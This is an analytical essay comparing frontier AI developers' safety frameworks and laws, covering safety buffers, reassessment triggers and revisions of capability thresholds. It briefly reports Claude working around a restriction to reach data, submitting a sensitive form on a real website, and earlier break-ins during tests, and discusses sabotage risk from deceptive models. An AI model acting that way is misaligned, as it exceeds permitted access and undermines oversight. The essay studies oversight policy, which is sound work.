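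The policy kept one early warning in units of human time. Anthropic considered a model below its thresholds for automated research as long as the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This served as an alert threshold, though it was not called one, and the 2.8 hours in the example falls within its range. In the current policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, though it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research "may be sensible".

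Google itself uses the term "alert threshold" for a level designed to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. The level can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, and the framework gives no numbers for it. Google may adjust its alert thresholds, or run its early warning tests more often, if the rate of progress suggests that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". In the formula, faster progress corresponds to a shorter d, and Google can respond by lowering A or shortening Δ.

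Google can also raise an alert threshold. When a model reaches one, the company studies how close the model is to the critical level. If it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, it may raise the threshold. This is reasonable if the study found something new. But if a developer raises the threshold every time a model reaches it, the threshold no longer works as a warning, and Google's framework doesn't say what evidence an increase requires.

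### Whether to state a number

The strongest argument for stating the buffer as a number is that every decision to wait already implies one. A developer that calls a model "sufficiently far" from a threshold and plans to test again in six months has assumed that the model's successors won't reach the threshold in that time. With a four-month doubling time, that requires a gap of at least 2.8-fold, even if the tests are perfect. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it and commits the developer to it before a finished model is waiting for release.

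Anthropic nevertheless had a good reason for dropping its number. A single multiple like 6× looked like a finding when it was mostly a guess, and it stayed fixed while the evidence changed. Publishing the inputs instead would address much of this objection, since a reader who thinks e should be 4 could halve the alert threshold and see how the assessment changes. A developer could still choose a convenient u, but outsiders could at least compare that value with METR's published intervals.

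For many thresholds, nobody can yet supply the inputs needed to calculate a buffer. A threshold defined as significant help to a novice making a biological weapon can't be expressed in hours, and there is no series of comparable test results from which to calculate a doubling time. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields besides software, though at very different levels, so the method may carry over once somebody builds the tasks. Until then, any multiple chosen for biological weapons would be falsely precise, and a developer is better off relying on expert judgement and an early alarm described in words.

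Large buffers also cause false alarms. A factor of 11.3 is three and a half doublings, so if the measurement was accurate and better elicitation would add nothing, the alert comes 14 months before the models reach the threshold. Requiring full safeguards for those months would be expensive, and staff would soon want to raise the alert threshold. The cost is much smaller if the alert only requires the developer to test further, with longer tasks, better scaffolds and outside testers. Those tests may then justify raising the alert threshold, for a reason anyone can check. If they show that skilled users get no more out of the model than the original testers did, e falls from 2 to 1 and the alert threshold rises from 2.8 to 5.7 hours.

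## Rules for when to assess again

Developers size a safety buffer for a certain interval between assessments, and the buffer becomes too small if the next assessment comes late. They therefore need a rule for when to assess again. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic and Google set fixed intervals, but their current rules depend much more on whether the company itself judges that something important has changed.

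### Four kinds of trigger

A *trigger* is a condition that, once met, obliges a developer to assess again. The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule, such as every six months. It works even if nobody has noticed a change, and outsiders can see whether the developer kept to it. But changes between the scheduled dates don't prompt an assessment, so under a six-month rule, a change that arrives at a random time waits three months on average before testing starts.

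A trigger based on growth in computation ties testing to the pace of training. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a rule of "every fourfold increase in effective compute" would call for a test about every 4.7 months. If progress became twice as fast, the same rule would call for a test about every 2.3 months. This trigger misses gains that need no training, such as a better scaffold. It can also miss a small model that uses little computation but is dangerous in one field.

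A developer can also run a few quick tests often and order a full assessment when scores rise. This trigger is a measured change in capability, so it depends on what the model can do rather than what went into it. It misses abilities that the quick tests don't cover, and it stops working once models score near the maximum.

The remaining kind of trigger is an event. For example, a developer might give a model access to customers' email, or a model might break into a real company during a test. Events can reveal risks that are unrelated to test scores. A developer can test before a planned event, such as a new deployment, but an incident triggers an assessment only after something has gone wrong. A model may also improve gradually without any event that would trigger an assessment.

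### Anthropic's schedule since 2023

Anthropic's first policy combined two triggers, a fourfold increase in effective compute and a three-month limit. In October 2024 the company extended the limit to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over improving their methods.

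Under the longer schedule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), testers first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if automated tests in risky fields showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation techniques had accumulated. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it could not measure what those techniques added. Models that qualified then went through comprehensive testing, which would ideally finish within about a month. Other models needed no more tests unless the officer responsible for the policy ordered them.

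These rules applied to existing models as well as new ones, whether or not the company planned a release. Even a model that had not changed was due for testing again after six months, by which time people might have learned to get more out of it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped effective compute as a trigger for reassessment. It required the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every public model and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. The company also had to publish an analysis between reports, called an *off-cycle* update, if it publicly released a model significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model posed significant extra risks.

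By July, Anthropic had changed three parts of this schedule:

- A Risk Report now describes the company's models as of a *coverage date*, up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted to make the reports more thorough without having to add last-minute developments.
- The comparison for a new public model now includes models analysed only in system cards. In February it was limited to the latest Risk Report, so a series of modest upgrades would eventually have triggered an update.
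- The 30-day rule for internal models now covers only misalignment and automated research. In February it also covered chemical and biological weapons. An internal model that is much better at biology no longer triggers an update by that fact alone, although a thief could still steal it.

A model released just after a Risk Report's coverage date could be public for seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Suppose a report comes out on 1 March with a coverage date of 30 January. It need not include a model released on 31 January, and the next report is not due until 1 September. The model's system card would appear at release, but Anthropic says it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness.

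The 30-day period starts when the company itself determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but note that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Neither off-cycle rule mentions incidents, so if a model that Anthropic has already assessed does something alarming, the policy doesn't require a new analysis before the next Risk Report. The company has published some anyway. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. It presented the report as part of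 an effort to publish on model behaviour more often than its system cards and Risk Reports allow.

### Google's two-part test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, set a timetable much like Anthropic's first one. Google aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The post *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* pointed out that the timetable was an "aim," not a commitment.

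Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company carries out a full assessment before it first offers a new frontier model externally, although it may make an exception for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Under the two-part test already described, it assesses a later version of the same model only if that version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk.

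To check the first condition, Google looks at a version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, usually when a round of post-training ends. To check the second, it may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. If an update only made a model better at translating poetry, it might meet the first condition but not the second, and Google could save its testers' time. Under the 2024 timetable, tests would have been due on schedule either way.

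The current rule is better at preventing untested releases than the 2024 framework, which did not link its tests to release dates. It is worse at catching changes outside the model. If a hobbyist publishes a scaffold that doubles an existing model's success at hacking, Google's reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold. The rule still does not require a new assessment, because the model itself has not changed. Google says it learns from monitoring after release and may test more often if progress speeds up, but neither statement sets a date.

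Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A developer can add a lot of ability after that run, so the two-part test may have to detect some very large changes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's new version, finds it improved overall but still reliant on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

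### OpenAI's six-monthly decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for reassessment both after certain events and on a schedule. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, the company updates its Model Report, the document that records its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The framework's examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model within OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident. The company also writes down foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, so its staff should know in advance what to watch for.

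OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It skips the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under European rules. Between full assessments, it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, but that wording doesn't oblige it to.

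OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework adds triggers that don't depend on European law. These include a major change in how the company deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, and an agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees use it.

### Duties in Europe, California and New York

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. It describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories choose the trigger points for lighter tests and can base those points on time, computation, stage of development or access to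 tools.

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The code's examples go further than OpenAI's and include new tools, more computing time per answer, near misses, incidents involving a similar model, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment and the report update before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the code does not define.

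For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send the European Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The code waives the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. OpenAI's version is slightly looser because it requires only that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A model that gained web access but no new capabilities would therefore be exempt under OpenAI's version but not under the code.

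The code lets a developer reuse earlier work if a new model is similar to a reference model. The new model must have no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks except for negligible or harmless gains, and have no known differences likely to raise the risk materially. The reference model must have been through the full assessment itself or on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. If a model qualifies for every risk, the developer can skip the outside evaluation and the six-monthly update. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's, which allow similar models to be grouped "with appropriate justification".

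California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and requires it to review the framework at least once a year.

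SB 53 is unusual in directly addressing internal use. A large developer must explain how it reviews its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The public does not automatically see these summaries.

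New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither law sets a similar deadline for assessing the model again after an incident.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Models used only internally | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Calendar; a significantly more capable public model; a significantly riskier internal model | Every 3 to 6 months; at release; 30 days after the company's finding | Covered for misalignment and automated research | Public, with redactions |
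| Google | A new frontier model; a later version that meets both parts of the test | Before external release | Periodic reviews above one capability level, with no stated interval | None in the framework |
| OpenAI | Its basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined; calendar | After a new risk assessment; a decision every six months | Covered in some cases, for risks of evading oversight | Details at launch |
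| EU code | The justification is materially undermined; calendar | Before a deliberate change reaches the market, otherwise a reasonable time; every six months | Lighter tests during development, but no Model Report until release | To the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| California and, from 2027, New York | A new or substantially modified model | By deployment | Summaries to the state, by default every three months | Public at deployment; internal-use summaries go to the state |

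Developers have to follow several of these rules at once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a single document can meet the demands of both the European code and SB 53, though it draws mainly on the European code.

### Twelve months under different rules

The following sequence is invented. A developer releases model A on 1 January after a full assessment, and publishes every report that any of the rules requires on the same day. Then:

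- On 1 March, a hobbyist publishes a scaffold that makes A much better at finding software flaws.
- On 1 May, the developer releases A2, a fine-tuned version of A with modest gains, equivalent to 1.25 times A's effective compute.
- On 1 August, the developer finishes training B, which has eight times A's effective compute, about what seven months of growth at 35-fold a year would produce. Staff start using B for automated research on 15 August, and the company does not release it that year.
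- On 1 October, a rival releases a model as capable as B.

The table shows what each rule would require if it were the only one the developer followed.

| Rule | Scaffold, 1 March | A2, 1 May | B, 1 August | Rival, 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Full testing from 1 July, after six months | Same, from 1 July | Full testing once B passes the fourfold mark during training | Nothing |
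| Anthropic, now | Risk Report by 1 July | Same report | Public analysis within 30 days of finding that B is significantly riskier | Nothing |
| Google, 2024 | Tests due by 1 April | Tests due by 1 July | Tests once B passes the sixfold mark during training | Nothing |
| Google, now | Nothing fixed | Quick check; full assessment only if both conditions hold | Full assessment only before external release | Nothing |
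| EU code | Update within a reasonable time if the scaffold undermines the earlier justification | Full assessment before release if the change undermines it; otherwise the update due by 1 July | Lighter tests, but no Model Report | Nothing |
| California | Nothing | Public report at release if the developer considers A2 substantially modified | Next three-monthly summary to the state covers any assessment of B's internal use | Nothing |

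The scaffold is the most revealing case because it could suddenly make an attacker more dangerous without any action by the developer. The EU code is the only rule in the table that could require a response to the scaffold itself. Under the two Anthropic rules and Google's 2024 timetable, the developer would address it at the next scheduled date, one to four months later. Under Google's current rule, the developer might never address it, since A2's own gains are modest.

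The older rules worked better for B. Under both the 2025 Anthropic policy and the 2024 Google framework, the amount of computation would have triggered testing before training ended. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company would have until 14 September to publish if it concluded on 15 August that B was significantly riskier, and until mid-October if it reached that conclusion a month later.

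None of the rules requires a new assessment when a rival releases a model, although the release changes the moving baseline for A, A2 and B. Anthropic would have to discuss the rival in its next Risk Report if it relied partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Google could take the rival into account when deciding whether to accept a risk. Both would consider the rival only after something else had prompted an assessment. A sensible extra trigger would be the release of any public model that clearly outperforms the best one the developer used as a comparison.

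### Frequent tests and thorough tests

Anthropic's reason for lengthening its interval is plausible. If comprehensive testing takes about a month, it takes up a third of a team's time on a three-month schedule and a sixth on a six-month schedule. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which is consistent with its team being overstretched. But longer intervals also suit a company that wants to release models quickly, and Anthropic could have hired more testers instead. The longer interval also requires a considerably larger safety buffer.

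Quick tests between thorough assessments can remove much of the delay in detecting important changes. Suppose these changes arrive at random, and a quick monthly test catches 80% of them after an average of half a month. The other 20% are caught by a thorough assessment held every six months, after an average of three months. The overall average delay is one month (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3). Thorough assessments every three months without quick tests would give an average delay of one and a half months and require twice as many thorough assessments.

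The comparison assumes that the quick tests cost little and that thorough testing catches everything. Under these assumptions, only the six-monthly assessment would find the 20% of changes that the quick test misses. Anthropic's 2025 policy included both quick checks and regular full assessments. Google's current framework includes quick checks but sets no regular date for a full assessment of an existing model. It promises a yearly review only of the framework itself.

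### The gap before internal use

Before a model is released, a company's staff may let it write code for the next model, run experiments or operate on internal systems, so a rule that applies only at release comes too late for risks from internal use. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a review process before internal deployment, but the public analysis required by the 30-day rule can come well after staff have started using the model.

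In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. Anthropic's policy page, updated two days later, still listed the July version as current, so the wait was not yet part of the policy.

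The promise covers only capabilities research, so staff can use the model for safety research or other work from the first day. It also sets a fixed waiting period and doesn't require a particular test result. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests but is only about half the month that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for comprehensive testing. In the invented sequence, the wait would end on 15 August. Even if Anthropic recognized the extra risk immediately, staff could then use B for capabilities research for 30 days before the company had to publish its analysis.

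Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, over which the waits would add up to 84 days. This is a strong objection to using the wait to slow AI down, but 14 days could still help testers if they had access to the model throughout and the authority to extend the wait.

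Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination.

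Outside testers could start earlier if they already worked inside the company. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's legislative proposals include embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. These evaluators could begin testing during training, when Anthropic's old computation trigger would have applied, instead of waiting for a finished report.

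Requiring a full assessment before anyone inside the company uses a model would be impractical, because testers have to use the model to assess it. A workable rule could let a small group test the model on isolated systems first. Wider use would begin only after the quick tests were complete, someone outside the development team had approved the results, and at least 14 days had passed.

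## Revising the thresholds themselves

A reader who compares two assessments needs to know whether the threshold changed between them. Suppose a model scores 60 against a threshold of 70, and its successor scores 75. The successor has crossed the original threshold, but if the developer has meanwhile raised it to 80, both models will be below the threshold in their assessments, and a reader who looks only at the conclusions will miss the 15-point gain. Developers can have good reasons to change a threshold, but a change made just before a model would have crossed the old one deserves suspicion.

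### OpenAI's levels and the Astra model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, 2026). OpenAI paused some internal development and planned further tests with government agencies and AI safety organizations (ANI, *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Less than four weeks later, it confirmed that Astra had reached the level (Kovacs, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, 2026).

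The re-scoring used OpenAI's April 2025 definition of Critical unchanged, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit Astra's results. The next definition won't have this advantage, because the people now revising the framework will know how Astra scored.

The April 2025 framework revised OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, which had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The company kept only the top two because the others didn't affect its decisions. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, but no safeguard depended on the line between low and medium. Removing that line didn't relax any rule, but outsiders lost an early sign that a model was moving up the scale. Dropping persuasion from the list of tracked risks, in the same revision, was a more substantial change, because a model's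 persuasion abilities can no longer trigger the safeguards required at High.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic introduced a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and has revised it four times since, most recently in July 2026. The table also includes the threshold's 2023 predecessor. ASL-3 and ASL-4 are Anthropic's names for increasingly strong sets of safeguards.

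| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The model can replicate itself and adapt without human help | ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Checkpoint: a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Threshold: automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating progress | Checkpoint: more tests and faster preparation. Threshold: stronger safeguards |
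| March 2025 | The same two conditions, now as separate levels | Entry-level researcher: ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment. Acceleration: at least ASL-4 security, and probably another written case |
| April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress through AI | A list of company plans, and recommendations for the whole industry |
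| July 2026 | The same, with a stricter definition of doubling | The same |

Anthropic explains in its changelog that it chose the 2023 threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching the new checkpoint therefore led to more testing instead of stronger safeguards.

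The two March 2025 levels addressed different dangers. The level for a model that could do a junior researcher's job required a written case about misalignment, because such a model might be able to sabotage the company's work. The level for a doubling of the rate of progress required protection against theft by states, because dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than anyone could test for them.

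Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, the same month it said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level threshold. By April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) no longer contained an entry-level test. A model could reach the new threshold by being able to replace the entire research staff, which is a far higher bar.

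Sabotage risk now has its own threshold, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting independently and deceptively. This threshold is closer to the actual danger, since a model with a senior engineer's permissions could do great harm without a junior researcher's full range of skills. But outsiders would find it even harder to judge whether a model has a "moderate capacity" for deception than whether it can do a particular job.

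### Why doubling means 81×

Anthropic defines a doubling in the rate of progress as two normal years' progress in a single year. Its example assumes that in a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together multiply effective compute by 9. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so the rate of progress has doubled if effective compute grows 81-fold in one year.

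Effective compute grows by multiplication, so growing 18-fold in a year is only about 1.3 times as fast as growing ninefold, not twice as fast.

If computation still grows threefold in this example, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress enough to supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that algorithms would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

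Research labour would have to speed up even more, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and computation equal importance, Cotra finds that the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. In the same model, AI that doubled researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and raise the overall rate in Anthropic's example by about a fifth. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

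The 2025 policy also used a doubling, but Anthropic measured it against the 35-fold annual growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024. Two such years would multiply effective compute by 1,225, which the company rounded to about 1,000. The 2026 versions give no measured baseline, because the ninefold year is only an illustration, so outsiders can't tell which version is stricter in practice. If the ninefold figure were accurate, a year of 300-fold growth would count as a doubling under the 2026 definition but not under the 2025 one.

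### Steady progress that depends on AI

The April 2026 version compared the actual rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, perhaps because good ideas were becoming harder to find, but AI kept it at the old pace. The comparison raised the awkward question of whether progress had doubled in such a case.

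In July, Anthropic answered no. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Another edit also made the threshold harder to meet. In April, the threshold required only that continuing the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem "likely to lead" to it.

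The table applies three versions to invented years. A pace of 1 is both the fastest earlier pace without AI and, for simplicity, the 2018 to 2024 average.

| Invented year | Actual pace | Pace without AI | May 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 2 | 1 | Met | Met | Met, if further acceleration seems likely |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1 | 0.5 | Not met | Met, on a literal reading | Not met |
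| The developer buys far more chips | 2 | 2 | Met | Not met | Not met |

Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. If other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI, progress may stay steady, which is a good reason to leave that case out of the threshold.

But in that case the developer already depends on AI for half its progress, and its staff may no longer fully understand the work. The acceleration could also appear suddenly if the slowdown ended, for example because new chip factories opened. METR had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking a large acceleration before full automation. An earlier warning level could cover heavy dependence on AI even when the overall pace is steady. Anthropic's policy allows for such a level but doesn't include one.

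### Reaching the threshold in November 2026

The July definition soon proved hard to apply. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used a leading indicator in the private report to calculate a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty in METR's own estimate, which ran from about 1.3 to 3, is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so a measurement this rough cannot show which side of the threshold the company was on.

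On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Waiting for observations would be risky, since the research behind a faster benchmark trend is over by the time the trend appears. However, outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

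The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the pace across models. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies when the pace of research has crossed the threshold but no single model has.

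The consequences are also weaker than under the 2025 policy, which required at least ASL-4 security at its acceleration threshold. The current policy lists plans such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. Protection against theft by states is now among the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has activated part of the policy.

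### Fixed tests and affirmative cases

A developer can also change a threshold's effect without redefining it, by changing how it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when it replaced tests fixed in advance with an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold.

Suppose a fixed test consists of ten tasks, and five successes trigger stronger safeguards. A model that completes four tasks does not trigger them, even if everyone suspects it would complete six with better tools. If the developer must instead make an affirmative case, it has to explain why four successes show that the model is far from the threshold, and the suspicion about better tools counts against that explanation. Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that if the company could not make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This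 improves on the fixed test by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests chosen in advance may miss new risks, they may be too cautious compared with the actual threshold of concern, and Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Later events support the last reason. If the board had approved Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research in 2024, those tests would no longer have worked by August 2026. By then they had become too easy to distinguish between the company's strongest models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

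An outsider can check a fixed test by counting successes, but an affirmative case depends on judgement, and the company making the case also decides whether it is good enough. A developer that chooses new tests for each model could still avoid this by publishing, before it runs them, the results that would count as crossing the threshold. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic went some way towards this by promising, "where possible", to describe the results that would show a model was no longer safe under its existing security. The current policy doesn't specify which evaluations will be decisive.

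### The dispute over binding commitments

People who want fixed thresholds can argue as follows:

1. A safety commitment is useful because others can rely on it when keeping it becomes expensive.
2. Keeping to a threshold becomes expensive mainly when a model approaches it.
3. If the developer can rewrite the threshold at that point, it will keep the old text only if it would have done the same without it.
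4. The commitment therefore tells outsiders nothing about what the developer will do.

Anthropic's record provides some support for this. Williams and Freund, who initially reacted rather negatively to the February 2026 rewrite, note that it dropped the earlier commitment to pause development if the required safeguards were not in place, but kept the existing protections. Anthropic also dropped the entry-level test within about two months of it becoming hard to rule out that a model met it. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

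Under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold definitions have gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. He also complains that the August report concedes versions of several objections without changing its conclusions. If a company applies the spirit of its rules, outsiders who have only the text will struggle to predict its decisions, even if the company is sincere.

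People who favor revising thresholds point to how little anyone knew in 2023. Early thresholds were proxies for danger, chosen before anyone had seen the models they would apply to. A strict rule based on a poor proxy can require expensive safeguards for a harmless model while letting a dangerous one through. It also takes up the time of the people best able to reduce the real risk. For example, Anthropic's three-month testing schedule left its teams less time to improve their tests. On this view, a company that keeps a threshold it knows is wrong protects its reputation for consistency at the expense of safety.

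Defenders can add that Anthropic never promised to keep the rules unchanged, since the 2025 policy set out a procedure for changing them. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The footnote gives this argument limited support, because the 2026 rewrite did not rely on that condition and instead responded to a situation that Anthropic expected but said had not yet arisen.

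The third step in the argument for fixed thresholds is the weakest. Even when nobody can forbid a company from rewriting its policy, the company needs its board's approval and has to publish the differences, which critics and its own staff will read. These obstacles did not prevent the changes of 2026, but they mean the policy still constrains the company to some degree.

The November announcement offers some evidence for both sides. Anthropic had made its threshold harder to reach in July and still declared it met four months later, based on expectations it could have kept private. A company that rewrote thresholds only to avoid crossing them would not have done this. But the announcement committed the company to less than it would have under the 2025 policy, because Anthropic had already turned most of the strictest requirements into plans and recommendations. How much a threshold binds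 a company depends on what happens once it is met, so comparing two versions requires comparing their consequences as well as their definitions.

### Four tests for a revision

Both sides can accept that a developer should correct a bad threshold. Four questions help them tell a correction from a weakening when the developer has an interest in calling every change a correction.

**Did the developer make the change before it knew the results?** A developer that doesn't know whether its next model will cross a threshold has less reason to move that threshold. It can show this by applying a new threshold only to models whose training starts after publication. Anthropic has moved slightly the other way. In 2025, it promised to publish a new version of its rules before any changes took effect, but now it may publish on the day they take effect.

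**Did the developer score its models under both the old and new thresholds?** Comparing the results shows readers whether the revision changed the verdict on any existing model, and how. METR (2026) did something similar when Anthropic planned to alter its February risk report. METR published one review of the original report and another that took the planned changes into account, explained the differences between them, and recommended that readers use the first.

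**Who approved the change?** At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to order outside reviews of Risk Reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval, but it cannot veto changes to the policy. A modest reform would let it veto changes that make a threshold harder to reach.

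When a developer revises a threshold, it helps to ask whether the developer published a reason that could turn out to be wrong. Other people can test the claim that "models with this ability don't need these safeguards", whereas "this better reflects our intent" is hard to dispute. It also helps to ask whether the reason would have justified the change if the latest model had scored much lower.

These questions matter most when a change makes a threshold harder to reach or weakens the measures it triggers. Tightening a rule needs less justification, though even a stricter rule can misdirect a developer's effort.

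### Two revisions compared

Anthropic replaced its replication threshold in October 2024 and removed the entry-level researcher test in early 2026. The table applies the questions to both changes.

| Question | Replication threshold, 2024 | Entry-level researcher test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the results? | Probably, in effect, because models were still far below the thresholds | No, because the company already found the test hard to rule out |
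| Scores under both versions? | None in the changelog | Only partly, for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Who approved it? | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |
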